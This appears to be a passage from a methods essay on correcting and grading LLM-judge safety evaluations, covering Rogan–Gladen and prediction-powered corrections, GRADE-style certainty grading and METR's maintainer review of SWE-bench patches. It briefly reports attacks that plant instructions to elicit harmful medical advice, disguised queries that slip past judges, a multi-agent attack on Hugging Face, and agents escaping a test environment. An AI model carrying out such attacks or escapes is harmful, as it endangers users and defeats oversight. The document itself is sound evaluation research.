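A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The outputs that the judge labels are a sample, and so are the outputs that researchers use to measure its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which Chungpa Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes both in its confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

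[ *j*(1 − *j*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *t*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here *j* is the judge's rate on *n* test outputs, *t* is the corrected rate, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration sample. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more outputs, but the other two shrink only when experts label more. The published interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each count, so that a perfect score on eight harmful outputs is not treated as proof that the judge catches every harmful output.

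If GPT-5.4-nano flags 44% of 1,200 new answers of the same kind as the 120 the physicians reviewed, the corrected rate is about 7%, with a 95% interval of 0 to about 24%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, which is based on 112 answers, so a million more judge labels would barely narrow the interval. The physicians' labels alone, 8 unsafe answers out of 120, give a more precise estimate here, with an interval of about 3% to 13%.

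*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when this happens. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, and judge labels are unlimited, the corrected rate is more precise than the same number of expert labels used directly only when

*t*(1 − *t*) > *q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)²

For the Rogan–Gladen estimate to be a good choice with a judge that is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, the true rate of harmful outputs has to be between 17% and 83%. If 5% of outputs are harmful, the judge needs to be right about 96% of the time, and if 1% are harmful, about 99%. Harmful outputs are often this rare in safety tests, so the estimate is a poor choice for many of them.

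The correction works as intended when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues tested it on win rates for six chatbots, using votes by human users as the reference and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It removed most of the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to distinguish chatbots of similar quality.

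Developers sometimes only need to know whether a failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags, then lower it to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's errors. If the limit is 10%, GPT-5.4-nano would flag about 46% of answers from a model exactly at the limit, given its error rates in the 120-answer set. For 1,200 judged answers, the method lowers the cutoff to about 39%. But this judge would flag about 40% of answers even if none were unsafe, so a perfectly safe model would usually fail. Using only the physicians' labels, a model could pass if they found no more than 6 unsafe answers in 120.

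### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses expert labels only to measure the judge's errors, although those labels can also be used to estimate the harmful rate directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes fuller use of the labels.

Write each label as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For any output, the expert's label equals the judge's label plus the difference between the two. Averaging over all the outputs, the expert rate equals the judge's rate plus the average difference. The judge can label everything, so its rate is easy to obtain. The average difference has to come from the calibration sample:

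estimate = judge's mean on all outputs + mean of (expert label − judge label) on outputs with both

A miss counts as +1 in the second term and a false alarm as −1. In the invented table, the judge made four misses and two false alarms on 100 outputs, so the correction is +2 percentage points. If the judge flags 10% of a new set, the corrected estimate is 12%.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same table was 16.4%. A third correction uses the share of harmful outputs among those the judge flagged (4 of 6) and among those it passed (4 of 94). Weighting these shares by the judge's 10% flag rate and 90% pass rate gives 0.10 × 0.667 + 0.90 × 0.043, or 10.5%.

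| Correction | Estimate if the judge flags 10% | What must be the same in the calibration sample and the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 16.4% | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12.0% | Average difference between expert and judge labels |
| Harmful share by verdict | 10.5% | Share harmful among flagged outputs and among passed outputs |

The three estimates differ because the judge flagged 6% of the calibration sample and 10% of the new set, and each method rests on a different assumption about what caused the increase. If the calibration sample is a random draw from the outputs under study, all three conditions hold and the estimates agree closely in large samples. If the new set comes from a more harmful model and the judge's error rates stay the same, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains correct.

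*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) made a similar comparison. When the calibration sample had a different base rate from the test set, the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which calibrates continuous scores, was off by 14 points when the base rate in the calibration sample was 30% or 70%. But in a separate comparison, its confidence intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. Researchers who can draw a random sample from the outputs they want to measure should usually prefer the more precise methods, while those who have to reuse an old sample have more reason to choose Rogan–Gladen.

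A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert labels. Researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest variance, so in large samples the estimate is never less precise than one from the expert labels alone. For GPT-5.4-nano and the physicians, the best λ is about 0.15, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the physicians' labels.

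### How many expert labels a judge can save

Arawjo gives a formula for the value of the judge's labels once PPI++ has corrected them:

effective expert labels = expert labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − expert labels / all outputs)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. In the 120-answer set, ρ² is about 0.09. If those answers were a random sample from 1,200, combining the 120 physician labels with the judge's labels would give an estimate about as precise as one from 131 physician labels alone. More than a thousand judge labels would add about as much precision as 11 physician labels.

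Better judges increase the effective size of the expert sample much more. A ρ² of 0.4 makes the sample act as if it were about 1.5 times as large, and a ρ² of 0.6 about 2.3 times. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The recommended minimum is 30 expert labels for each condition compared, but this is only enough to make the statistics behave reasonably, and 30 outputs may contain no harmful ones.

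*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no stronger model to judge them.

For example, suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are harmful and that the judge labels 99% of outputs correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy catches every harmful output, so all its errors are false alarms, and these are as common as the harmful outputs. It flags 2% of outputs, and half of those flags are wrong. Its ρ² is about 0.495, so even unlimited judge labels would reduce the number of expert labels needed by just under half.

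The limit does not apply when judging is easier than behaving well. In the same example, a judge that made no misses and only one false alarm per 1,000 outputs could reduce the number of expert labels needed by about 90%. The case for judges is therefore strongest for harms that are easy to recognise once they have occurred.

### Corrections that make a comparison worse

All these methods need a suitable calibration sample, stable judge errors, and trustworthy expert labels. Stability is the easiest condition to overlook when researchers compare models, because it takes less work to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result.

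*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests this shortcut on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The correction more than doubled the error, and the whole interval had the wrong sign.

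The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so error rates measured on one model did not apply to the other. Measuring them separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true value.

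The paper recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. This is good advice, but a shared correction can still be wrong when these values are acceptable. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the models and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind and excluded a tie. For close comparisons, separate calibration samples are worth the extra labeling.

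Calibration can also fail if researchers adjust the judge's prompt after reading its mistakes on the calibration sample, because the judge will then look more accurate on that sample than elsewhere. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on separate examples, and counts even informal changes made after looking at disagreements between the judge and the experts as contamination.

Errors in the expert labels are harder to deal with, because each correction treats those labels as the truth. For example, calibrating a judge to one of the two clinicians who disagreed about the answers to cut-short messages would give a very different rate from calibrating it to the other, and neither result would be a statistical mistake. The unreliable physician in the clinical study is a worse case. If that physician's labels had been the only calibration sample, no one could have detected the errors from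 the formulas.

### Grader effects

The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* takes a broader approach. Instead of correcting a single rate, it models every score in terms of who gave it and what they were scoring. Its framework uses Bayesian generalised linear models, a family of regressions that can handle ratings, yes-or-no labels and choices between two answers. For yes-or-no labels, a simple version might be

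log-odds of "harmful" = baseline + effect of the tested model + effect of the grader + effect of this grader on this model

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a "harmful" label to the probability of a "harmless" one. The grader effect describes how strict a grader is in general. If experts label 10% of outputs harmful and the judge's effect is 1 unit higher than theirs, the judge will label about 23% harmful. The last term describes any extra strictness or leniency towards a particular model, such as a judge's leniency towards models from its own family. Researchers can also add a term for length or style.

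This suits the problem in Afrasyab's data, where GPT-5.4-nano was much harsher on Gemini than on Grok. *Skewed Score* also attaches uncertainty to each effect, which can help show whether an apparent bias might be due to chance. But a model with more terms needs more data. The 120-answer set had only about 30 answers and two unsafe ones for each tested model, which is too few to estimate separate effects well. With so little evidence, the results of a Bayesian analysis depend heavily on the researchers' initial assumptions.

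A grader effect also measures how graders differ, not which of them is right, so researchers still have to justify using the experts as the reference. They also need the experts and the judge to grade some of the same outputs, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise they can't tell whether the judge is strict or its batch of outputs was unusually harmful.

### Records without expert labels

Old records often lack items labelled by both the judge and experts. For example, the count of about 700 participants in the Hugging Face attack comes from a judge with unknown error rates, so any correction has to assume values for them.

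One option is to try several error rates, as in the earlier estimates of 630 and 875 participants. This range is more informative than the single figure of 700, but it depends on guessed error rates. If the judge could have missed half of the participants, the upper limit would need to be much higher.

Medical statisticians use a more systematic version of this approach, called bias-adjusted meta-analysis, to combine studies with known flaws. Assessors estimate how far each study's flaws probably shifted its result and how uncertain that shift is. The analyst then subtracts the expected shift from the result and adds the shift's variance to the sampling variance.

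Suppose a judge labels 10% of some archived outputs harmful, with a standard error of 1 point. Assessors think the judge overstates the rate by about 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The adjusted rate is 7%, with a standard error of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval is about 2.6% to 11.4%. Labelling more of the archive with the same judge would reduce the 1-point standard error but not the 2-point uncertainty about the judge's bias, so the interval could never become much narrower than about 3% to 11%.

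*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* assumes limits on the judge's error rates when estimating the harmful rate. The limits can come from outside sources, although the paper derives its own from expert labels. Its basic method had up to about 9% less mean squared error than the comparable alternatives, with the largest gains when expert labels were scarce. The estimate is somewhat biased if the true error rates fall outside the limits.

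An assumed bias should be a last resort, because researchers can often add expert labels to old records. Experts could measure the judge's errors directly by reading a random sample of the Hugging Face transcripts. This would be expensive because the transcripts are very long, but even a few dozen expert-labeled transcripts would be better evidence than an assumed bias.

### A corrected rate beside its raw inputs

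A corrected rate has a clear estimand, the share of all answers that the physicians would call unsafe. With a suitable calibration sample, it would stay close to 6.7% on average in the clinical example. Buying more physician labels would narrow its interval but would make the pooled rate drift. Judge and expert labels can therefore contribute to one number if the expert labels are used to correct the judge's.

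The corrected rate depends on assumptions that the raw results do not need. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore asks authors to name the correction, describe the calibration sample and report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. Authors should also give the judge's rate and the experts' rate, with the number of outputs behind each. Readers can then recompute the corrected rate with a different specificity, or use the experts' rate if they doubt the whole correction.

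Readers can also use the raw inputs to spot a failed correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* cuts off its interval at 0% and 100%, which is reasonable when chance pushes an estimate slightly out of range. But if Afrasyab had corrected the evidence-prompt rate with a specificity of 0.60 and applied the same cutoff, −26% would have become 0%, and the prompt would have appeared to eliminate unsafe answers. Readers could tell that the correction had failed if the judge's rate of 24.7% were printed next to the false-alarm rate of 40%.

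## Grading the quality of a safety number, with medicine's GRADE system as the model

Statistical corrections deal with a judge's measured errors but not with badly chosen cases, vague criteria or unchecked labels, so readers still have to decide how far to trust a result. Medicine has a widely used system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for making such decisions explicit. An informal group began work on it in 2000, partly to end the confusion caused by many competing grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations now endorse or use it.

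### How reviewers rate certainty

In GRADE, reviewers first define the question and choose the outcomes that matter, such as strokes and serious bleeding for a blood thinner. They gather the relevant studies, estimate the treatment's effect on each outcome, and rate their certainty in each estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. The same trials can therefore give high certainty about deaths and low certainty about quality of life.

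The starting level depends on the type of study. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low certainty. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be similar on average. In an observational study, people who take a drug may already be healthier or sicker than those who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove the difference.

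Reviewers then move the rating for stated reasons. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering it and three for raising it. Most have a counterpart in AI safety tests:

| Reason | Meaning in medicine | Possible counterpart in a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Down: risk of bias | Flaws in a study push its result one way | A judge raises more false alarms on one system |
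| Down: imprecision | Too few data to pin down the effect | A physician sample contains only six unsafe answers |
| Down: inconsistency | Studies disagree without a good explanation | Two evaluators rank the same models in opposite orders |
| Down: indirectness | The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question | Test prompts differ from ordinary use |
| Down: publication bias | Unwelcome results stay unpublished | Developers disclose only some of their tests |
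| Up: large effect | The effect is too big for likely biases to explain | One jailbreak method scores at least 58 points above another |
| Up: dose-response | A larger dose has a larger effect | Unsafe answers increase steadily with pressure on the model |
| Up: opposing bias | Remaining biases would have hidden the effect | A judge known to miss harm still finds a lot of it |

The same flaw can matter for one outcome and not for another. Knowing which patients got the drug can distort an assessor's ratings of pain but hardly a count of deaths. Reviewers also consider how much the flawed studies affect the overall result. If substantial evidence from sound studies differs importantly from the results of the flawed ones, Guyatt and colleagues use only the sound studies. If the two agree, they use all the studies and do not lower their rating of the evidence.

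This rule suits judge and expert labels fairly well. In *TAF-MED*, the judge's labels nearly matched the physicians' and could add to the evidence, but in Afrasyab's study the physicians' labels deserved priority. AI researchers can also use the expert labels to correct the judge's, an option medical reviewers usually lack when they combine finished studies.

Summary tables in medical reviews list the certainty of the evidence separately from the size of the effect, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. Standard wording also helps to keep the two apart. In the GRADE phrasing given in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (2026), a treatment "reduces" a risk if the evidence is high-certainty, "probably" reduces it if moderate, and "may" reduce it if low.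 Similarly, an attack success rate of 96% has low certainty if it comes from a search for refusal phrases, while a rate of 0.5% could have high certainty.

The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as confidence that the truth lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. A grade therefore applies to a claim, and one number can support several claims. The records of the Hugging Face incident give high certainty that more than 100 agents joined the attack, but much lower certainty that the number was between 650 and 750.

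### Expert opinion and expert labels

Older hierarchies of evidence often ranked expert opinion lowest. GRADE doesn't treat it as a category of evidence, because an opinion is a conclusion that experts nearly always base on something, whether trials, a series of patients or half-remembered cases. Reviewers should look for that underlying evidence and rate it. If an expert can't say what it is, others can't judge how trustworthy the opinion is.

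Expert annotation under written criteria is much closer to systematic observation than to expert opinion, and it would be a mistake to mark it down as the latter. When a physician labels 120 chatbot answers without knowing which model wrote them, others can count the labels, compare them with a colleague's and check them against the answers. They can't do that with a physician's opinion that a chatbot is dangerous.

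The difference is one of degree, since experts use judgement both to write the criteria and to apply them. When the criteria can reasonably be read in two ways, as with the clinicians who disagreed about conditional advice, a label depends partly on the expert's view of good practice. Clearer criteria and a second rater help to show how much the label depends on that view.

### The critics and the replies

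*Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics have questioned whether randomised trials should always start at a higher level than other studies. A careful observational study can be more informative than a sloppy trial, and for rare or slow harms a trial may be impossible. Evidence about how a treatment produces its effect also has no category of its own among the eight reasons.

GRADE's starting level is provisional. Trials can lose their high rating, and rigorous observational studies with large effects can gain certainty. Guyatt and colleagues also allow a single-group study to provide high certainty about harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. Their example is a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 had gone to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. These events are so rare without the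 procedure that a control group would add little.

Reviewers can also use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for non-randomised studies, to assess confounding in each study instead of assuming it by starting the rating low. Guyatt and colleagues say that the two approaches should lead to the same final rating. These replies answer much of the criticism about observational studies, but less of the criticism about mechanisms. Reviewers can consider mechanisms when they judge whether evidence from one group of patients applies to another, but can't easily use them to raise a rating.

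The other main criticism is that raters disagree. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge reports that agreement is low among people using RoB 2, a standard tool for judging bias in trials, and that teams have applied ROBINS-I incorrectly. Reviewers also set different thresholds for calling a study high-risk. One review required a single serious flaw, another required two flaws out of seven, and a third required three out of eight.

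Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable, but doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number. They recommend simpler tools and an explicit statement of the threshold. This won't make reviewers agree, but it lets a reader find the step where they diverged. It also offers some protection against people using GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies, which happens often according to *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ.

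### What carries over to AI tests

The most useful parts of GRADE for AI safety are that it grades each claim separately, gives reasons for each grade, and rates certainty separately from the size of the effect. Its starting levels, which depend on whether a study was randomised, carry over poorly. Randomisation makes groups of patients comparable, but an AI tester can give two models exactly the same prompts, or give the same model two different instructions. The choice of prompts and the labels are usually bigger threats to the validity of an AI safety result than a lack of randomisation.

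Many safety numbers are plain rates, with no comparison between a treated and an untreated group. For these, random selection plays the role that random allocation plays in a trial. A random sample of last month's real conversations could be better evidence about ordinary use than a new test with invented prompts, even though the sample is retrospective. Retrospective data should therefore lower a grade only if the way people kept or selected the records could distort the rate.

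Evidence about mechanisms deserves more weight in software than GRADE gives it. Running the code proved that the archived folder check had a defect, and no larger sample of judge scores could have been more convincing. Similarly, finding an open route out of a test environment is strong evidence that agents can escape, though it doesn't show how often they will.

Safety grades also go out of date faster than medical ones because developers keep changing their models. A grade should therefore include the model version and test date, and expire when either no longer matches the claim.

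Researchers who borrow these ideas should not call the result a GRADE rating. The GRADE Working Group publishes minimum requirements for using the name and discourages "modified GRADE approaches", which would bring back the confusion GRADE was meant to reduce.

### A grading sheet for one number

A grading sheet for a safety number could have nine entries:

| Entry | What to record | What should lower the grade |
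|---|---|---|
| Data origin | New test or old records, dates, model version | Records that omit an unknown share of events |
| Case selection | Where the cases came from and how many were eligible | Cases chosen for their outcome, if the claim is about ordinary use |
| Label source and version | Program, judge model and prompt, or the raters' training | A judge of unknown version, or a mixed set with no record for each item |
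| Written criteria | Definition of harm, cutoff, treatment of unusable labels | Missing criteria, or criteria changed after seeing the results |
| Blinding | What labellers knew about the system and about other verdicts | Knowledge that could sway a subjective label |
| Number of raters | Raters per item, not only in total | One rater for items on which competent people could differ |
| Agreement | Agreement before discussion, by type of label | Disagreement large enough to change the conclusion |
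| Checked sample | Its size and how researchers drew it | Selection by the judge's verdict, without reweighting |
| Error rates per system | Counts of correct and incorrect labels for each system | Only an overall accuracy, if the claim compares systems |

Each claim could start with a grade of "high" and lose one level for a serious failure, or two if the failure could reverse the conclusion. Adding up the failures would be misleading, because several entries on the sheet can reflect the same problem and some problems hardly matter for a given claim. An unreported entry should count as a failure if a plausible answer would change the conclusion. Two people could still disagree about what is "serious", as users of GRADE do, so the sheet would need testing before anyone relied on its grades.

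How a study treats unusable labels can dominate its result. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested whether attackers can make a model give harmful medical advice by planting instructions in a question or in documents it reads. The LLM judge had to return its verdict in a fixed format. It always did so on the 150 items used to select the judge, but in the main test only 72.8% of its 8,515 verdicts were usable. Lee and colleagues cautiously counted the other 27% as unsafe, and also reported results without them.

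The unusable verdicts cannot have been spread evenly. One model had an unsafe rate of only 1.6% on one type of attack, so at most 1.6% of the verdicts on those answers were unusable, and the share elsewhere must have been above 27%. Counting unusable verdicts as unsafe can therefore distort comparisons as well as raise the rates. Two clinicians also scored 300 answers and reached a kappa of 0.62, but Lee and colleagues correctly say that this shows the clinicians' consistency and not the judge's accuracy. The kappa therefore belongs under agreement on the sheet, and the entry for error rates stays empty.

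Reports may also need to break down a judge's error rates by type of case. In the Chinese safety benchmark by Yang and colleagues, seven automated judges detected between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers to disguised queries. For the disguised queries that asked for lines whose first characters spelled out a risky phrase, they detected only 1% to 14%. A judge's average error rate would be useless for correcting results on those queries.

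### Mixed labels in a Chinese benchmark

The same benchmark shows why a mixed set of labels needs a record for each item. Yang and colleagues first had three LLMs label each of the 37,660 answers as safe, unsafe or disputed. What happened next depended on how far the three agreed:

| First three labels | Provisional label | Share checked by experts |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | Their shared label | 20% |
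| Two against one | Label from a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% |
| All differ | Label from Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |

Where experts checked an answer, their label replaced the models' label. This uses expert time sensibly, since the hardest cases get the most attention. But the finished set contains labels from three sources, and the published records don't show where each label came from. The paper also doesn't report how many labels came from experts, how often the experts overturned the models' labels, or how well the experts agreed with each other.

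The most important missing figure is how often the experts overturned unanimous answers. They checked a random 20% of those answers, so the overturn rate estimates the error rate in the unchecked 80%. If it was 1%, readers could largely trust the remaining labels, but if it was 15%, thousands of them could be wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can miss errors that the models share.

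Readers also need to know each answer's chance of being checked. Suppose there are 1,000 answers and the experts find the following:

| First three labels | Answers | Checked | Unsafe among checked | Estimated unsafe in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 900 | 180 | 27 | 135 |
| Two against one | 80 | 32 | 16 | 40 |
| All differ | 20 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 228 | 51 | 185 |

The experts called 51 of the 228 answers they checked unsafe, or 22.4%. This is too high an estimate for the whole set because they checked a larger share of the difficult answers. Each checked answer represents five answers in the first group, 2.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third. With these weights, the estimate is 185 of 1,000, or 18.5%. This assumes that the checked answers in each group were selected at random.

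This would require each record to include the first three labels, the provisional label, the final label and its source, and the probability of an expert check. A developer could publish all of it without releasing the confidential policy behind the labels.

The gaps affect some claims more than others. All four models gave unsafe answers to disguised queries at least 10 percentage points more often than to plain ones. The automated judges also disagreed with the reference labels more often on most kinds of disguised query, so the reference models may have found these harder too. The two groups of queries were also not perfectly matched. Moderate certainty still seems fair for the claim that disguised queries drew more unsafe answers. The exact rates and the seven judges' error rates deserve a lower grade until the source of each label is known.

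### Error rates with the wrong denominator

Error rates can also be misleading when the labels are sound. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, each worded as a question about the past, present or future, or as a mixture. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, called 64.8% of the 1,440 answers unsafe. Two experts then labelled 270 of them as a check.

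The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for the judge. Both appear to be shares of all 270 answers, though a false positive rate is normally a share of the *safe* answers and a false negative rate a share of the *unsafe* ones. The judge agreed with the human labels on 234 answers, and the paper counts 26 misses (9.6% of 270), which leaves 10 false alarms (3.7% of 270).

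The usual rates can be recovered from the judge's precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that were correct. The paper puts this at 94.4%, which with 10 false alarms means that the judge correctly flagged between 167 and 170 answers. With 167, the full table is:

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

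The false positive rate is 10 of 77, or 13.0%, and the false negative rate is 26 of 193, or 13.5%. Using 170 instead of 167 changes neither rate by more than about half a percentage point. The judge therefore flagged safe answers more than three times as often as a reader would infer from the published figure.

The mistake makes almost no difference to the overall result. The Rogan–Gladen formula raises the 64.8% to about 70% with either the published or the recalculated error rates. But the mistake does affect the result for questions about the future, where the judge labelled 42.8% of answers unsafe. The published rates raise this figure to about 45%, while the recalculated ones lower it to about 40%.

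Said and Sani treat their unsafe rates as lower bounds because the judge missed more unsafe answers than it wrongly flagged safe ones. This was true in their sample, where about 71% of answers were unsafe. But with error rates of about 13% for both safe and unsafe answers, false alarms outnumber misses once fewer than half of the answers are unsafe. If the judge made errors at the same rates on questions about the future, its unsafe rate for those questions is probably too high.

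The paper's agreement figure may have a similar problem. The paper reports a kappa of 0.692 between the two experts, but the table above gives the same kappa between the judge and the human labels. This could be a coincidence. If not, the paper does not report how well the experts agreed with each other.

There are no separate error rates for each model either. In a separate check of 150 answers, the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe, while both rated 40% of Claude's safe. Said and Sani interpret the gap as the Gemini judge favouring a related model. If the 150 answers were divided equally among the models, the eight-point gap is only four answers out of 50. That is weak evidence of favouritism, though it fits the pattern in larger studies.

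The finding that questions about the past drew more unsafe answers than questions about the future would keep a fairly high grade, because the raw rates are 84.4% and 42.8% and the correction widens the gap. The claim that Claude was safer than GPT-5.1 would get a low grade, because their unsafe rates differ by less than three points and the judge's errors on each model are unknown.

### Maintainers' reviews of code that passed its tests

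Experts make errors too, and a review METR published in March 2026 shows one way to allow for them. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, an AI agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches that pass.

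Four maintainers from three projects reviewed patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. A rejection therefore covers more problems than a failed test, and does not necessarily mean that the code was dangerous.

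A strict or inconsistent maintainer might reject good code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest acceptance rate to expect for good patches and divided each model's rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

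METR's adjustment is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen formula, with "acceptable" in place of "harmful". A sensitivity of 0.68 means that maintainers accept 68% of acceptable patches. A specificity of 1 means that they never accept a bad one. The formula then becomes:

adjusted rate = (acceptance rate + 1 − 1) / (0.68 + 1 − 1) = acceptance rate / 0.68

The human-written patches provide evidence for the first assumption but not the second, because METR did not include patches known to be bad. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, instead of 50%. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects, in which case 68% would overstate how often they accept good code they haven't seen before, and the adjustment would be too small.

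On average, the maintainers' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR summarizes this by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The rejection rate calculated from its averages is about 62% before the adjustment and about 44% after it.

METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. That uncertainty alone would put the adjusted share of rejected patches between about 30% and 52%. "Roughly half" is near the upper end of that range, but even the lower end is a large discrepancy between the test results and the maintainers' decisions.

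Safety researchers could use the same method by mixing answers of known status into the experts' queue. They should include both harmful and harmless answers, to measure both missed harms and false alarms. The known answers need to be about as difficult as the rest, or the experts will look more reliable than they are. This would have been especially useful in the clinical study with the unreliable physician.

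METR's study also shows why each claim needs its own grade. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions appeared in all three projects, at 18, 23 and 43 points after the adjustment, and was far larger than its standard error. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same problem. For the models and projects tested, the claim that the tests overstate how much code maintainers would accept deserves a high grade. The same claim about newer models or other software would get a lower grade for indirectness.

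METR also estimated that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the difference was reversed. METR calls this weak evidence, and it would merit a grade of low or very low, even though it used the same cases, maintainers and blinding as the main result.

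## Reporting different kinds of evidence side by side

A grade applies to one claim, but most safety reports contain several results that deserve different grades. Researchers have to decide which result to present first, which to keep separate and how to explain disagreements between results. Three publications from 2026 kept different kinds of results separate, each for a different reason.

### Three tiers in the agent-skills study

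Liu and colleagues had eight comparisons of a coding agent with and without the plugin-upgrade skill. They sorted the comparisons into three tiers, mainly by how much of the original record survived and how consistent the scoring was.

| Tier | Comparison | Gain with the skill, in points (95% interval) | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal | GLM-5.3-Flash, 16 tasks | 4.92 (0.31 to 10.86) | Answers, verdicts and run records all survive |
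| Historical | Five models, 21 to 56 tasks each | From −3.07 to 10.67 | Different tasks, graders and ways of averaging |
| Supplementary | A newer Qwen run, 16 tasks | 6.72 (−12.42 to 26.25) | Answers and the judge's reasons are missing |
| Supplementary | GLM-5.3, 22 tasks, three rounds | 1.59 (−1.36 to 5.80) | The judge changed in the third round |

The focal comparison has the fullest archive, with the 64 reports, the judge's decision on each criterion, and records of how a script selected the tasks and in what order the agent ran them. Without the reports, Liu and colleagues could not have had two other models rescore them or found the defect in the folder check. Nobody can check the Qwen run in these ways. Its gain is larger than the focal one, but its interval includes a substantial loss.

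The GLM-5.3 verdicts survive, but a different judge scored the third round, which had the largest gain, at 6.59 points compared with 1.93 and 3.18 in the other two. More than two-thirds of that gain came from a single task, on which the answer written without the skill scored zero. It is hard to tell how much the change of judge contributed.

Pooling the five gains from the historical comparisons would give a simple average of 5.7 points, or 3.7 if weighted by number of tasks. The weighted average is lower because the only model that did worse with the skill also had by far the most tasks. An author could defend either average, but neither would describe any particular model, set of tasks or grader.

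Authors who choose their main result after seeing the data can choose a flattering one. That does not seem to have happened here, since the same GLM-5.3-Flash model gained 9.27 points in its historical comparison. But the runs accumulated during development without a common plan, so readers have to check for themselves.

The study's abstract presents its headline figure well, because someone who reads only the abstract learns where the 4.92 points came from and how fragile the figure is. It includes the source, an archive of 64 reports on 16 tasks, and the fact that correcting some of the judge's decisions moves the interval to zero or across it.

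### Separate layers in *EvalSafetyGap*

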